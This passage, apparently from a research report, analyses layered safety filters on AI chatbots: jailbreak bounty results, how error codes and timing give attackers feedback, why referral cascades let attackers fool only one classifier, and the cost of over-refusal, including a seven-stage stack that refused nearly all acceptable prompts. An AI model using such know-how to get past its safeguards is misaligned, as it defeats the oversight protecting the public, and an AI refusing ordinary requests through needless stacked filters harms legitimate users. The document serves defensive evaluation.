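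Repeated blocks can also make later attempts harder. OpenAI has told users of its GPT-5.6 models that sending many risky-looking requests can trigger temporary checks on everything they send, in both ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The filters' bypass rates would then fall as the attack went on, so an attacker who needed many attempts would need even more than in the example.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company bills for certain blocked requests, even when the user gets no output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It does this only in categories where it measures few false positives, including biology, because the charge also falls on legitimate users. A charge per attempt makes evasion more expensive with or without feedback, but feedback still cuts the total by a factor of about 14.

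An attacker who prepares on a substitute avoids most of these penalties, because failed attempts there don't lead to account closures. In the test by McKenzie and colleagues, the transferred attack needed at most 40 attempts per request on the target. If the operator closed each account after ten blocks, the attack would use at most four accounts per request, or about 12 per successful request, not counting any attempts spent choosing among the prepared solutions. Preparation took 15 hours on a specialised chip, compared with 507 for the attack that relied on feedback. The transferred attack succeeded less often but would have been harder for the operator to notice.

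### The case for giving reasons

Concealing which filter blocked an attempt also keeps legitimate users from knowing how to fix the problem. They could try again if an innocent prompt had produced a forbidden picture, but would need to change their wording if it had triggered the prompt filter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that its filters also read files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can lead to a block.

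Providers in 2026 disclose a lot about what blocked a request. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three formats for developers: a filter that interrupts an answer returns a refusal code, a failed input check returns an error, and the chatbot's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. McKenzie and colleagues advised removing this kind of distinction after finding that the interface to Claude Opus 4 revealed which component had blocked a request. Developers have a legitimate use for it, because their software can resend a request to another model when a filter refuses it.

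Google's image services reveal more. The message for a blocked prompt in Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* says that the prompt contains sensitive words and suggests rephrasing it. An optional setting returns the categories of harm with confidence scores, which could show an attacker whether a failed attempt came closer to passing. Google Cloud also publishes a list of codes that show the category and whether the filter acted on the prompt or the picture.

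By contrast, the error described in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* includes the policy area but not the filtering stage. Users can ask support to restore their access if they think OpenAI has limited it by mistake.

Appeals depend on such information. In a complaint about YouTube, GFF, a German civil-rights organisation, argues that users can do little to contest a wrong moderation decision if they aren't given adequate reasons. Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. It requires them to give "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict a user's content or suspend an account because the user's information is illegal or breaks their terms.

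It is unclear whether this applies to a blocked chatbot request. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that the European Commission has given ChatGPT that designation and that OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the resulting obligations. But the Act leaves unclear whether search engines are hosting services. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that they are, and that ChatGPT qualifies because it stores prompts and the custom chatbots users build, but they acknowledge that scholars disagree.

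Even if they are right, Article 17 concerns information that the user provided. A prompt fits that description better than a picture the service generated and then withheld. The duty to explain would apply most clearly if a service closed an account over forbidden prompts.

The quoted requirement does not oblige a provider to name the filter. A service could tell the user which policy the request appeared to break and how to appeal, with the same wording and delay whichever filter blocked it. This would give most users what they need, but it would not help a user who only needed to retry the same image prompt. And if only one filter enforced the policy, naming the policy would still identify the filter.

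Appeals staff and outside testers need the full record, which the operator can give them privately. Without each stage's verdict, testers can't measure how often the filters fail together. If they also lack feedback that real attackers can get from timing or error codes, they may report that evading the stack takes 1,000 attempts when an attacker with that feedback needs 70.

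## How long do deployed stacks hold out against skilled testers?

Skilled testers now need hours or even weeks to get past some complete stacks that once took minutes. Developers and government institutes have measured this by paying people to attack the whole system. The results show much less about what each stage contributes, because these groups rarely had the same people attack the stages one at a time.

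### Anthropic's first bounty

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained on synthetic examples, which another language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden content called the constitution. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put one classifier on the prompt and one on the answer of a chatbot that Anthropic had also trained to refuse. The forbidden content was help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

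Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 actively participated, spending roughly 4,720 hours, though that estimate could be off by a third or more. A report fully succeeded if it got all ten forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports did, although nine met that standard for more than six questions. Anthropic paid out a total of $95,000. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a bug that kept sending text to the user after the output classifier had flagged it.

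The stack held through 4,720 hours of attacks by skilled testers, but it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for anyone to deploy it. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals and 23.7% to the computation required. The paper's evidence that this version works comes from automated attacks, whose success rate fell from 86% to under 5%, and not from those hours of human testing.

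Sharma and colleagues also re-ran a sample of the testers' prompts with parts of the stack removed. Without any safeguards, 16% of the prompts produced a harmful answer. Refusal training lowered this to 14%, adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because testers had changed what the questions asked to get them past the safeguards.

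### What each part of the 2026 version contributed

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs. It counted a high-risk vulnerability each time a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts per vulnerability | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
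|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier that refers cases to a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe that refers cases to a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Replacing two classifiers with one doubled the number of attempts testers made per vulnerability found, so the number of stages was a poor guide to the system's strength. The single classifier judges each answer in the context of the prompt, which the old output classifier could not do. It was also larger than the old output classifier, so some of the gain may come from size.

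In the two designs that use less compute, a small classifier refers suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which decides whether to block them. An attacker needs to fool only one of the two, so in Schneier's terms the attacker has alternatives and can choose the easier one. In a true stack, either classifier could block an exchange, and the attacker would have to fool both. For example, if the small classifier misses 1% of attacks, the larger one would clear 2%, and those failures are independent, about 3% of attacks get through, compared with 0.02% in a true stack.

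The arrangement lowers computing costs. The small classifier can flag freely because it refers traffic to the larger one instead of refusing it, and the larger one reads only about 10% of the traffic. The number of attempts per vulnerability did not change, while the computing cost fell to less than a fifth of what it had been. Much of that saving came from a newer, more efficient version of the larger classifier, which by itself cut the cost to a third.

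In the final design, a probe on the chatbot's activations replaces the small classifier. It adds almost no computation because it reuses activations the chatbot has already computed. For a chatbot with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe refers about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system decides those cases on a weighted average of both scores.

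Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the two detectors complement each other by running them on about 7,000 exchanges saved from human testing. The probe alone let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, almost as few as the larger classifier. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's worked substantially better than using either alone, while averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers helped only modestly. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the larger classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other.

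This is good evidence that a probe adds something another separate classifier doesn't, at least on stored attacks. But a correlation between scores doesn't measure φ, because it covers every exchange and not only the failures. The researchers also chose the best weighting on the same exchanges they used to measure the result, which would inflate it, though equal weights did nearly as well.

### Thirty hours or 1,736

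Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final design, and the one person who found a high-risk vulnerability needed 30 hours. Both figures describe the evasion cost, but the first measures the testers' combined effort and the second measures one successful tester's time, so a developer or a critic can cite whichever supports their argument.

The tester who succeeded spent thirty hours on the attack, but that figure excludes the time spent by everyone who tried and failed. If successes arrive at random and at a steady rate, an attacker chosen in advance should expect to need about 1,700 hours. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single success, which would be compatible with anything from about 300 to nearly 70,000 hours. A hundred people who searched at the same time and shared what they found would need an average of about 17 hours each.

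The improvement over the older designs is uncertain for the same reason. If the final design were as easy to get past as the separate input and output classifiers, testers would find at most one vulnerability in about one in seven tests of this size. For the two designs that use less compute, Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced half the questions and gave testers sample questions with the marking scheme. These changes probably made the testers more effective, so they may hide some of the improvement.

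No tester in the bounty got either of the lower-compute designs to answer all eight questions, but this result covers only the people who entered. Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the version with the small classifier, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Attacks that got past the filters could also make the model's answers worse. Under two attacks of the kind that had defeated the separate classifiers, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The researchers don't find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

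### The UK institute's forty-fold rise

The UK AI Security Institute tests models from several companies, so its figures don't depend on one developer's choice of testers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. A 40-fold increase from ten minutes, for example, would be just under seven hours.

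The rise applies to certain categories of request on the best-defended models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher from the institute says that his team needs about ten minutes for less protected kinds of request, and that the latest models might take half an hour from some providers and five hours from others. An average over providers or topics would therefore mean very little. The institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

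No post title in the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 list mentions a newer figure for expert time. A February 2026 post introduces an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can do most of the search, expert hours would no longer measure evasion cost well, and testers would also have to report computing costs and the number of attempts.

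The institute's hours can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. The institute's experts are professional testers, while Anthropic's bounty included both professionals and motivated newcomers, and the two programmes set different standards for success.

### The 2026 system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several stages of protection around its newest model, starting with training the model to refuse. Quick classifiers, some of which read the model's activations, check whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Any one of them can refer the conversation to a slower model that reasons about the policy and blocks high-risk answers. To get past these two stages, an attacker has to fool either all the quick classifiers or the slower model. In higher-risk uses, a probe can also pause an answer while another check determines whether it is harmful.

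For biology, OpenAI trained the refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". The aim is sound, but separate training may not achieve it, since the students who wrote 27 programs separately still made many of the same mistakes. In its account of its safeguards, OpenAI doesn't report how often the stages fail together.

Tested without the filters, Astra refused 98.2% of a fixed set of adversarial prompts about severe biological risks, compared with 10.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In cybersecurity the figures were 91.5% and 59%. OpenAI built the set from prompts designed to beat earlier models, which exaggerates the difference. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company had concentrated on the filters for GPT-5.6 and then put more work into the model's own refusals for Astra. If outside testers now need longer to get past the stack, part of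 the reason is that an existing stage, the model's own refusals, improved.

Outside testing produced few numbers about effort. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that the safeguarded Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private firms also searched for jailbreaks, with feedback on what different stages had blocked, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The card doesn't give their hours, which makes it hard to judge how much effort a jailbreak would take. If testers find nothing in 3,000 hours, one can be 95% confident that the average time per success is at least 1,000 hours, again assuming a steady rate of success. If they find nothing in 30 hours, that lower bound is only ten hours.

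OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks, which the company says it has addressed. One measured part of that search took about 200,000 hours on a standard graphics processor, not counting the attacking models. The search had access to the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, which made it easier than an outsider's search. OpenAI doesn't say how many jailbreaks it found, so the cost per jailbreak can't be compared with Anthropic's bounties.

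Anthropic has kept the design from its research. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Opus 5 use a probe on all traffic and a trained classifier on whatever the probe flags. According to Anthropic's system card for *Claude Fable 5*, the service responds to a flag by switching to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing. Fable 5 therefore scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. An attacker who triggers the filter still gets an answer, but a weaker one, and a test that counts only refusals would miss this.

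### From hours to prevented misuse

The hours matter only if they stop someone. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues estimates how often they would. Suppose an attacker without safeguards in the way makes Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success later:

chance with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days

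Experts estimate how many people attempt the crime each year, how long they persist, and how much harm a successful attempt causes. The model combines these estimates with the delay to calculate the expected harm per year.

As an invented example, suppose 20 attackers a year each need 30 days of answers from the chatbot for a 10% chance of success, and half of those remaining give up every 30 days. Without safeguards, ten attackers last long enough and one is expected to succeed. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, only an eighth of the 20 attackers last the required 90 days, and the expected number of successes falls by three quarters, to 0.25.

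If a universal jailbreak takes five days to find and then works for every question, the attacker needs 35 days, the expected number of successes is 0.89, and the safeguards prevent only a ninth of the misuse. The amount of misuse prevented depends on the delay over the whole project, which the time to the first jailbreak doesn't measure.

Stages that only add to the attacker's time can still multiply the protection. In the example, every 30 extra days halves successes, so two stages that each add 30 days cut them to a quarter. This depends entirely on when attackers give up. If one in twenty would never give up, those attackers alone account for 0.1 successes a year, however long the stack delays them.

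Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false and that developers must compensate with cautious estimates. The model assumes that the chatbot changes only the time an attacker spends, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. The testers must be more capable on average than the novices they stand in for, with equal resources and a real incentive to succeed. These conditions are plausible for a lone novice, the only kind of attacker the case covers.

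The assumption that attempts are independent seems the weakest. Once one person publishes a working jailbreak, the effort needed to evade the filters falls for everyone on the same day. Clymer and colleagues propose continuing to test after release, letting testers search public and black markets for jailbreaks, and correcting the deployment within a month. In one of their simulations, risk crosses the acceptable limit three months after the safeguards fail completely, so a correction within a month would be soon enough. A month would be too long for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, and they leave that problem open. They call the whole calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

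### What the hours can't show about separate stages

If the same testers, held to the same standard of success, need more hours to evade the stack, then the whole stack has become harder to evade. To find out whether the difficulty of the stages multiplies, those testers would also have to attack each stage alone. Suppose one stage takes them 10 hours, another 20, and both together 35. The times have roughly added. Multiplication would apply to attempts rather than hours. At ten attempts an hour, the stages take 100 and 200 attempts, so the pair would take 20,000 attempts, or 2,000 hours. A developer who reported only that the time had risen from 20 hours to 35 could rightly claim progress, but would have no evidence of multiplication.

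| Source | Evidence on the whole system | Evidence on separate parts | Same testers against each stage alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 4,720 hours of human testing | Testers' prompts re-run with parts removed | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Human testing of four designs | Probe and classifiers compared on stored attacks | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Expert time on two models | None in its headline figures | No |
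| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Automated search and four outside firms | Model alone, under automated attack | No |
| Clymer and colleagues | Proposed test of most safeguards together | Account bans, tested by another team | No |

Clymer and colleagues come closest to giving a rule for combining stages, but they assume the rule rather than test it. They add the time lost to bans, which is reasonable because a working jailbreak still works from a new account. But this doesn't show whether stacking two filters multiplies the effort needed to evade them.

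Sharma and colleagues found that the input classifier cut attack success from 14% to 2%, and the output classifier then cut it to 0.5%, a quarter of what was left. They didn't report the success rate against the output classifier alone, so we can't tell whether the two classifiers failed independently. A rate of 3.5%, a quarter of the original 14%, would mean that they did, while a rate of 0.5% would mean that the input classifier added nothing. Even then, the result would apply only to their sample of prompts, which came from people who were attacking both classifiers at once.

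Such tests exist elsewhere. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked their seven stages separately and together, but they used automated attacks on a small open chatbot. OpenAI published how often each stage of its image service missed the same pictures. The testing of Astra may have produced similar data for a language model, since the outside firms received feedback from different stages. The data can show joint failures only if OpenAI kept running the later stages after an earlier one had blocked a request.

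## What does another filter cost legitimate users, and how is its worth tested?

Any filter in a stack can block an acceptable request, and a single block leaves the user without an answer. An added filter can therefore cause more false refusals even if it stops few attacks. It can also slow every request and use more computing power.

### How false refusals combine

Suppose three stages each block 5% of acceptable requests. If they do so independently, an acceptable request gets past all three with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857, so the stack refuses 14.3% of acceptable requests. If all three block the same requests, the stack refuses only 5%.

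Two filters protect less when they miss the same attacks, but they block fewer legitimate requests in total when their false alarms overlap. A pair can miss different attacks and still block many of the same acceptable requests. In Yang's study of filters for AI agents' commands, the fixed rules and the DeepSeek judge each raised a false alarm on 17 of 246 harmless commands. Six of these commands were the same, so the pair raised false alarms on 28 commands in total. If the errors were independent, about one command would have been shared and the total would have been about 33. Their misses on forbidden commands were almost uncorrelated (φ was about 0.06). An operator would want this combination, but the evidence for it is six commands, and the other four judges shared at most one false alarm with the rules.

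### Seven stages that refused nearly everything

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured false refusals for the seven stages they put around a small open chatbot. They used 100 acceptable prompts written as counterparts to their harmful ones, and 400 from *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of harmless requests that look risky. A typical borderline request is a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for.

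| | Counterpart prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| Filter for improbable text | 8% | 16% |
| Filter for odd strings of characters | 8% | 16% |
| Probe on an early layer of the chatbot | 15% | 17% |
| Majority vote over altered copies of the prompt | 20% | 31% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Added instruction that encourages refusal | 39% | 86% |
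| Refused by at least one stage, each tested alone | 60% | 90% |
| Refused by the assembled stack | 83% | 99.5% |

Independent refusals would have produced a rate of 81% on the counterpart prompts, compared with the actual 60%. That gap overstates how much the stages' own refusals overlap, because every stage's rate includes the 8% that the chatbot refuses by itself, and multiplying the seven rates counts those refusals seven times. Counting them once lowers the independent figure to about 68%, assuming that no stage undoes them.

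The assembled stack refused every prompt that any single stage had refused, plus 23 that none had. The stages' separate results can be combined to predict the stack's refusals only if each stage just passes or blocks a prompt, but two of these stages change what the chatbot does. One adds an instruction to the prompt, and the other has the chatbot respond to several slightly altered copies and goes with the majority. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to interactions between stages. For example, a chatbot that has received an instruction encouraging refusal may decline most of the altered copies of a prompt it would have answered in its original form. These changes also affect the activations that the probes read. Running the two stages together without the other five would test this explanation.

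The guard model alone let 3% of attacks succeed and refused 26% of the acceptable counterpart prompts, while all seven stages let 2% succeed and refused 83%. Adding the other six stages blocked another 57 of every 100 acceptable prompts, for a gain in security too small to distinguish from chance. Removing the guard model from the full stack let through only one more acceptable prompt in 100 but raised attack success to 57%.

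Nobody would deploy this stack. In an earlier version of *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) say they deliberately included near-duplicates, such as the two probes, to compare similar stages. They advise treating the stack's refusal rate as an upper limit on the burden that depth places on legitimate users. The 99.5% figure also applies to requests that look risky, which are a small part of ordinary traffic.

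### A threshold that works on one collection

A filter that scores requests needs a threshold, which operators can set by choosing what share of acceptable requests they are willing to block. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe's threshold to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. The probe then blocked 1.8% of 400 requests from that collection, 15% of the OR-Bench prompts and 26% of the counterpart prompts.

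The counterpart prompts cover much the same subjects as the harmful ones, so a probe that reacts to the subject will block them too. The early-layer probe seems to do this. It scored 0.87 at distinguishing two harmless collections from each other but only 0.64 at distinguishing harmful prompts from acceptable ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of such a filter's false refusals would probably affect people with good reasons to ask about dangerous subjects, such as nurses and security engineers.

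The same filter can also perform very differently at another point in the stack. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tests filters on AI agents that plan and carry out physical tasks. The guard model Llama Guard raised false alarms on 2.68% of safe cases when it checked what the agent perceived, but on 18.39% when it checked the agent's plan, probably because a detailed plan contains verbs that look dangerous out of context. For another guard model, adding the agent's camera image cut false alarms at the planning stage from 26.76% to 18.12%, but the image also diluted the signs of danger, which let more attacks through.

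### A more accurate filter that adds nothing

A filter's accuracy when tested alone poorly predicts how much it adds to a stack. Yang started with three judges, counted the forbidden commands that all three missed, and checked how many of those an added filter caught. The table gives totals over all four groups of three that can be formed from four judges, so the same command can count more than once. If a filter only refers a command to a human, the strict count treats the command as missed and the lenient count treats it as caught.

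| Filter added to three judges | Missed when tested alone (strict) | New catches (strict) | New catches (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 | 31 |
| Rules with an extra pack for cloud systems | 11.1% | 86 | 31 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 | 21 |
| A simpler list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 | 2 |

The extra pack cut the rules' own misses by 20%, but the stack as a whole caught nothing new. On the collection of cloud commands, where the pack helped the rules most, all four judges had already caught every command that it newly caught. An operator who looked only at the rules' accuracy would have seen an improvement, even though the pack made no difference to attackers.

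The rules and an average judge miss about the same share of commands, but under the strict count the rules add almost four times as many catches. The rules catch commands that the judges miss, whereas a fourth judge mostly catches the same ones as the other three. The list of 50 patterns also works differently from the judges, but it adds very little because it misses so much.

The pack also made the rules look less independent of the judges. On the cloud commands, the lenient score for the rules and one of the judges fell from 1.75 to 1.61 multiplication-equivalent layers because the rules now missed fewer commands overall. The pair still missed exactly one command together, so operators should count what the stack newly catches before acting on a change in such a score. Yang tested only one pack, so this doesn't mean that better rules never help.

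### When a referral counts as a catch

The judges differed in how often they referred a command to a human. GPT-5.5 did so for 47 of the 560 forbidden commands, the other judges for between 2 and 17, and the rules for 3. If a referral counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 misses 1.4% of forbidden commands and is easily the most accurate judge. Otherwise, it misses 9.8% and its accuracy is unexceptional.

Counting referrals as catches changed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in GPT-5.5's favour. For example, when GPT-5.5 joined the other three judges, it appeared to catch 21 new commands, but it had blocked only 13 of them and referred the other eight. In an older set of verdicts, counting referrals also changed which addition looked better. The rules added 68 catches and a fourth judge added 21 when only blocks counted, compared with 20 and 22 when referrals counted too.

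Which count is right depends on what happens to requests after they are referred. Suppose a service refers 5,000 requests a day and its reviewers can read 1,000. If the service lets the other 4,000 through by default, the forbidden ones among them are misses, and if it holds them back, the acceptable ones are false refusals. Yang had no data on human reviewers and reports both counts.

### Delay and computing

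In the simplest arrangement, each stage waits for the one before it, so the delays add up. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) gives the total as the sum of the times for the prompt filter, the chatbot and the output filter, plus two trips over the network if the filters are outside services. It cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn across different guard models.

Much of that range reflects the type of filter and the hardware. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) found that matching text patterns took less than a millisecond and a full sequence of local checks took 2.5 milliseconds. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard model that must answer nine in ten calls within 100 milliseconds. Its median response time was 19 to 25 milliseconds, and nine in ten calls finished within about 61 milliseconds, not counting network time. The model outputs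 only one token, allow or block, so nearly all the time goes into processing the input text.

Each added filter makes a delay more likely, just as it makes a false refusal more likely. If each of three filters is slow on one request in ten, independently of the others, 27% of requests meet at least one slow filter. Running two prompt filters at the same time would reduce the wait to the time the slower one takes, with the same amount of computation.

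*NeuroFilter* (2026), which proposes probes as a cheaper alternative to guard models, notes that attacks are rare, so a filter's running cost comes almost entirely from ordinary requests. Putting a cheap filter first therefore saves little if it only blocks attacks. If it blocks 1% of traffic, the expensive filter still has to process the other 99%. The large savings in Anthropic's newer designs came from using a cheap stage to clear most exchanges without further checks.

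Testers should measure delay on requests that get an answer. In the tests on embodied agents, Llama Guard's text-only check of the plan was the only filter that appeared to make the agent faster, with runs taking 91% of the usual time. But the check also raised many false alarms, so the time saved may have come from tasks it stopped early.

### A test procedure

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) recommends judging a filter on security, efficiency and usefulness together. It measures these by the attacks that get through, the added delay and memory use, and the acceptable requests refused. The following procedure applies the same principle to a stack of filters. It draws mainly on advice from Yang and from Alotaibi and Ahmed, and on their mistakes.

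1. Send the attacks and the acceptable requests to the model with no filters. On a second chatbot, Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but barely changed the results, because nearly all of those prompts would have failed anyway. Without this test, the probe would have looked like strong protection.

2. Run each attack at least three times with fresh random choices. Three runs against the unfiltered Llama 2 agreed poorly on which requests succeeded, with correlations between pairs of runs of 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After two runs, Alotaibi and Ahmed seemed to have a clear result about which stages failed together, and the third run removed it.

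3. Test each stage alone. This is cheap and shows which stages do anything. Two of the seven blocked none of the 800 attack prompts on the first chatbot.

4. Test the assembled stack in the order in which it will run, then remove one stage at a time. Estimates from separate tests were too optimistic about false refusals, and also about security when the guard model was absent (47% attack success predicted, 57% measured).

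5. Use at least two kinds of attacker, and let both adapt to the whole stack. Testing with only the first of the two automated attacks would have made the guard model look much stronger than it was.

6. Count false refusals on requests that nobody used to set the thresholds, and include both ordinary traffic and requests that look risky. For image services, *OVERT* (2025) provides 4,600 acceptable prompts of the second type and 1,785 unsafe ones. Small sets are not enough for strict targets. If a stack refuses none of 100 requests, its true rate could still be 3%, and showing that the rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 requests without a refusal.

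7. Report the stack, the attacker and the model together, including the model version that actually answered. In Yang's study, a different version from the one requested answered 50 of one judge's 112 batches, and for 36 of them the only sign was a field in the log.

An attack may find nothing because it is weak. In the earlier version of their study, Alotaibi and colleagues attacked the six stages without the guard model and found no prompt that got past them. In the later version, they changed the search and the thresholds, and the same kind of stack let through more than half of the attacks. An operator who relied only on the first test would have overestimated how much protection six weak filters provide together.

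Testing every combination of filters quickly becomes impractical, since ten filters already give 1,023 combinations. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reduces the number by first choosing the best options at each point in the sequence, then testing combinations of those. It scores them on attack success, preserved usefulness and memory use. This method could discard a filter that performs poorly alone but would have caught what the others miss.

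### Choosing between three changes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has one guard model that refuses 1% of acceptable requests, and the operator will accept 2% in exchange for better protection. A test of whether another filter is worth adding has to compare the options at the same rate of false refusals, because almost any filter can stop more attacks by refusing more requests of every kind.

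Any of three changes would raise false refusals from 1% to 2% of acceptable requests. The operator could set a stricter threshold. It could add a similar guard model from another company, which would refuse 1.5% of acceptable requests on its own, but a third of those are requests the first model already refuses. Or it could add a filter that matches text patterns, which would refuse a different 1%.

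The operator tests each option against uninformed users, who reword requests without knowing the filters, and informed users, who have studied them. The pattern filter alone lets through 40% of the uninformed group's attempts and 95% of the informed group's. It fails independently of the guard model, so multiplying their miss rates gives the share of attempts that get past both. The second guard model misses 60% of the uninformed group's attempts that the first one missed, and 75% of the informed group's.

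| Option | Passed by uninformed attackers | Passed by informed attackers | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current guard model | 10% | 20% | none |
| Stricter threshold | 7% | 16% | none |
| Similar guard model | 6% | 15% | 60 ms |
| Pattern filter | 4% | 19% | 1 ms |

The pattern filter is the best choice against uninformed attackers, although it is by far the least accurate when tested alone. It is the worst choice against informed attackers, because they can avoid its patterns. The similar guard model beats the stricter threshold by one percentage point against either group, but it requires running a second model on every request.

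To weigh the acceptable requests refused against the attacks stopped, the operator also needs to know how common attacks are. Suppose the service receives a million acceptable requests and 1,000 forbidden ones a day, and each option refuses another 10,000 acceptable requests. Against uninformed attackers, the pattern filter stops 60 more forbidden requests, so it refuses about 167 acceptable requests for each extra one it stops. The similar guard model refuses 250 and the stricter threshold 333. Against informed attackers, the pattern filter refuses 1,000, the similar guard model 200 and the stricter threshold 250. Refusing 200 acceptable requests to stop one forbidden request might be justified if the forbidden request is for help with a biological weapon, but hardly if it is for a mildly violent picture.

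If most of the harm comes from casual misuse, the operator should add the pattern filter. If most of it comes from a few determined people, the stricter threshold is the sensible first step because it achieves nearly as much as the second guard model with no extra delay or computing. The test may not be able to distinguish the stricter threshold from the second guard model. Telling a 7% bypass rate from a 6% one takes about 9,500 forbidden requests per option if each option gets its own sample, though running both on the same requests would probably take fewer.
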